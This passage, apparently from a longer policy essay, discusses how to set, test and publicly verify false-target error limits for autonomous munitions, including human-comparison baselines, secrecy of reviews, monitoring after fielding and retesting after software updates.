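Neither the US rules nor the treaty articles set a number, so someone has to choose one or explain why no number will do. One proposal is a fixed limit, such as a false-target rate of at most 5 percent in every permitted cell. A fixed limit lets everyone know the requirement before the trial. Testers can calculate how many trucks they need, and a developer whose software narrowly fails can't argue afterwards that the limit was unreasonable.

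Critics of fixed limits object that the same rate does much more harm where the munitions pass more trucks, so a limit chosen for empty country could be far too loose for a highway. Defenders can answer by setting limits according to the traffic and the consequences of a wrong attack, as the directive's language about consequences allows. Such limits are easier to defend, but they give people more to argue about before the trial.

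Another proposal would require the weapon to do at least as well as the people it would replace. If the army will otherwise shell the same road based on a tired observer's report, rejecting software that errs less often would leave civilians worse off. This is the best argument against demanding near-perfection from a machine, but it depends on a human error rate that armies seldom have. The press figures for Project Maven, for instance, include no human error rate for snow.

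Showing that software is on par with crews also takes a large trial. Suppose each mistakes 3 percent of trucks for guns. For an 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the software's error rate is no more than one percentage point worse, testers need about 3,600 trucks for the crews and another 3,600 for the software. Showing that the software's error rate is below a fixed limit of 4 percent takes about 2,200 trucks and no crews. Testing both on the same trucks reduces the number needed to show parity if they tend to misidentify the same ones.

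The people in the comparison must also work as they would in war. A fresh analyst with five minutes for each image sets a higher standard than an observer under fire, so a developer would prefer to be compared with the observer. Both should be allowed to decline to answer, because a crew that holds fire when unsure will attack fewer trucks than one forced to choose. Even equal error rates per truck do not mean equal harm, because an army may use a cheap munition on many more roads, and the munition's errors may all come on one day.

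Opponents of any threshold think both proposals measure the wrong thing. They believe a decision to kill requires a person who can judge the situation and answer for the result, however low the system's error rate. They can also argue that trials test recognition rather than lawfulness, and that an enemy will look for whatever the trials left out. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest.

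The objection is strongest for weapons that attack people, whose status may depend on a gesture or a wound. It is weaker for missile defense, where the target is a missile and a person may have no time to judge. The imagined munition falls in between, because a self-propelled gun is military by nature but its crew may be trying to surrender. Supporters of thresholds can also point out that people already fire artillery at places they can't see, and that requiring human judgment does not make it accurate. This reply does not address the point about responsibility, which no trial can resolve.

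For equipment such as guns, a fixed limit in each cell is the most workable rule for approval, because a reviewer can check it from counts. The human comparison then helps the reviewer decide whether the limit is too loose. If ordinary crews mistake 1 percent of trucks for guns in daylight, a limit of 5 percent for software needs strong justification.

### Results that nobody outside can check

Outsiders can seldom find out which limit an army chose, let alone whether a weapon met it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked the Pentagon about its reviews under Directive 3000.09, a spokesperson replied that the Department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon, so outsiders could not learn even whether a given weapon had been reviewed.

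Some of this secrecy has a sound military reason. The sample statement names a kind of netting that hides guns from the software, and an enemy could use that information to hide its own. If a table of false-target rates showed that the software often mistakes covered trucks for guns, an enemy could send covered civilian trucks past the munitions and film the results. Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this kind of risk in a June letter, asking how the Pentagon balances rapid adoption against enemy manipulation designed to cause civilian harm or friendly fire.

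Secrecy also protects weak claims. The developer in the earlier example could have put the 98.5 percent figure in a press release and kept the snow results classified. Outsiders could not have discovered the difference, and officials who wanted the weapon quickly would have had little reason to mention it.

An army could disclose much of the method without revealing the system's weaknesses. It could publish the definition of an error, the confidence level, the minimum number of encounters per cell, whether an independent team held the test data, and whether every permitted cell met the limit. Reviewers from outside the program who hold security clearances could see the full table. The testers could deposit a sealed copy of the test plan with a legislative auditor before the first flight to prevent later changes.

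This arrangement would require the public to trust the cleared reviewers, and the reviewers to have the staff and authority to reject a claim. The table cannot stay entirely secret, because launch crews need to know that snow is excluded, and an enemy may capture their instructions. Developers should assume that the limits will eventually leak, and test what happens when enemy gun crews move only in snow.

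### Monitoring after approval

Approval rests on a forecast of how the weapon will be used, which can first be compared with events once the weapon is in service. The Department of Defense requires a monitoring regime before fielding, to catch changes in the environment, the input data or the way forces use the weapon. The department's manual also requires programs to set the criteria that trigger new testing, and testers to enable timely detection of drift, a gradual change in the data the software receives.

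The number of incidents reported in service is hard to interpret without knowing how much the weapon was used. Five trucks attacked in 50 launches and five in 5,000 would look the same in a repository that recorded only failures. For every launch, the army should record the software version, the conditions, the number of objects observed and each object's score. These records would also include near misses that no witness on the ground could report, such as a truck whose score stayed just below the threshold.

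Finding out what the munition hit is harder. Suppose munitions strike 100 objects, and reconnaissance later inspects 40 of the sites and finds 36 guns and 4 trucks. An estimate that 10 percent of all strikes were wrong would be fair if someone had chosen the 40 sites at random, but drones inspect the places they can reach, on days when they can see. If the other 60 strikes took place in snow, the inspections provide almost no evidence about them, and the true number of trucks could be anywhere from 4 to 64.

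An army can reduce this gap by choosing strikes for inspection at random and recording which of the chosen sites nobody managed to reach. The munition can also transmit its last images before impact, for people to label without seeing the software's output. Both methods are incomplete, because inspectors may not reach every site, jamming may block the transmission, and a final image may not show what was under a tarpaulin. Reports from civilians and aid organizations can reveal strikes that the army's own checks missed, especially where the army has no access.

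Strikes also provide no direct information about guns that the munition flew past. To estimate the miss rate, analysts need all the camera's recordings, including those from flights that ended without an attack, and another source that shows where the guns were. Without these, a munition whose software has stopped recognizing a newly covered gun may look very safe because it attacks hardly anything.

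Under the sample statement, all launches stop after a known strike on a non-target. The evaluator then has to decide whether the claim allowed for the error or whether the error is a sign that the claim no longer holds. Suppose the approved error rates and the expected traffic imply that one strike in ten will hit a truck, and the army inspects 20 strikes chosen at random. If the claim still held, five or more trucks would turn up about 4 percent of the time. If the share had risen to three in ten, they would turn up about 76 percent of the time. Five trucks would therefore be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing approval pending new trials, provided that the evaluator set it in advance. Four or fewer would not prove that the claim still holds, since that result would occur about 24 percent of the time even if the share had risen to three in ten.

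The likely remedy is a software update, and the Department of Defense requires testing to show that AI-based weapons can be reprogrammed quickly. Quick updates are valuable when an enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, but test results from the old version no longer establish how reliable the software is. Retesting only the condition that the update was meant to fix is not enough, because new training images can make software worse at recognizing other vehicles, as they did in Shaya's radar experiments.

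Testers can save time by running the old and new versions on the same stored recordings. Suppose that, across 1,000 trucks, the new version corrects 10 errors but makes 2 new ones. It makes 8 fewer errors overall, but if both new errors involve the same model of truck, testers should fly past more trucks of that model before release. Recordings gradually become less useful as a test when they are reused, so testers should add new vehicles to the independent dataset before each major update. Under the Department of Defense manual, that dataset is expected to grow over time.

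While the new version is in trials, the army may be able to go back to an earlier one, a capability the manual also asks testers to support. The earlier version's error rates apply only if the camera, threshold and conditions are the same as in its trial. If the army replaced that version because the enemy had adopted a new cover for its guns, its miss rate from before the covers appeared no longer applies.
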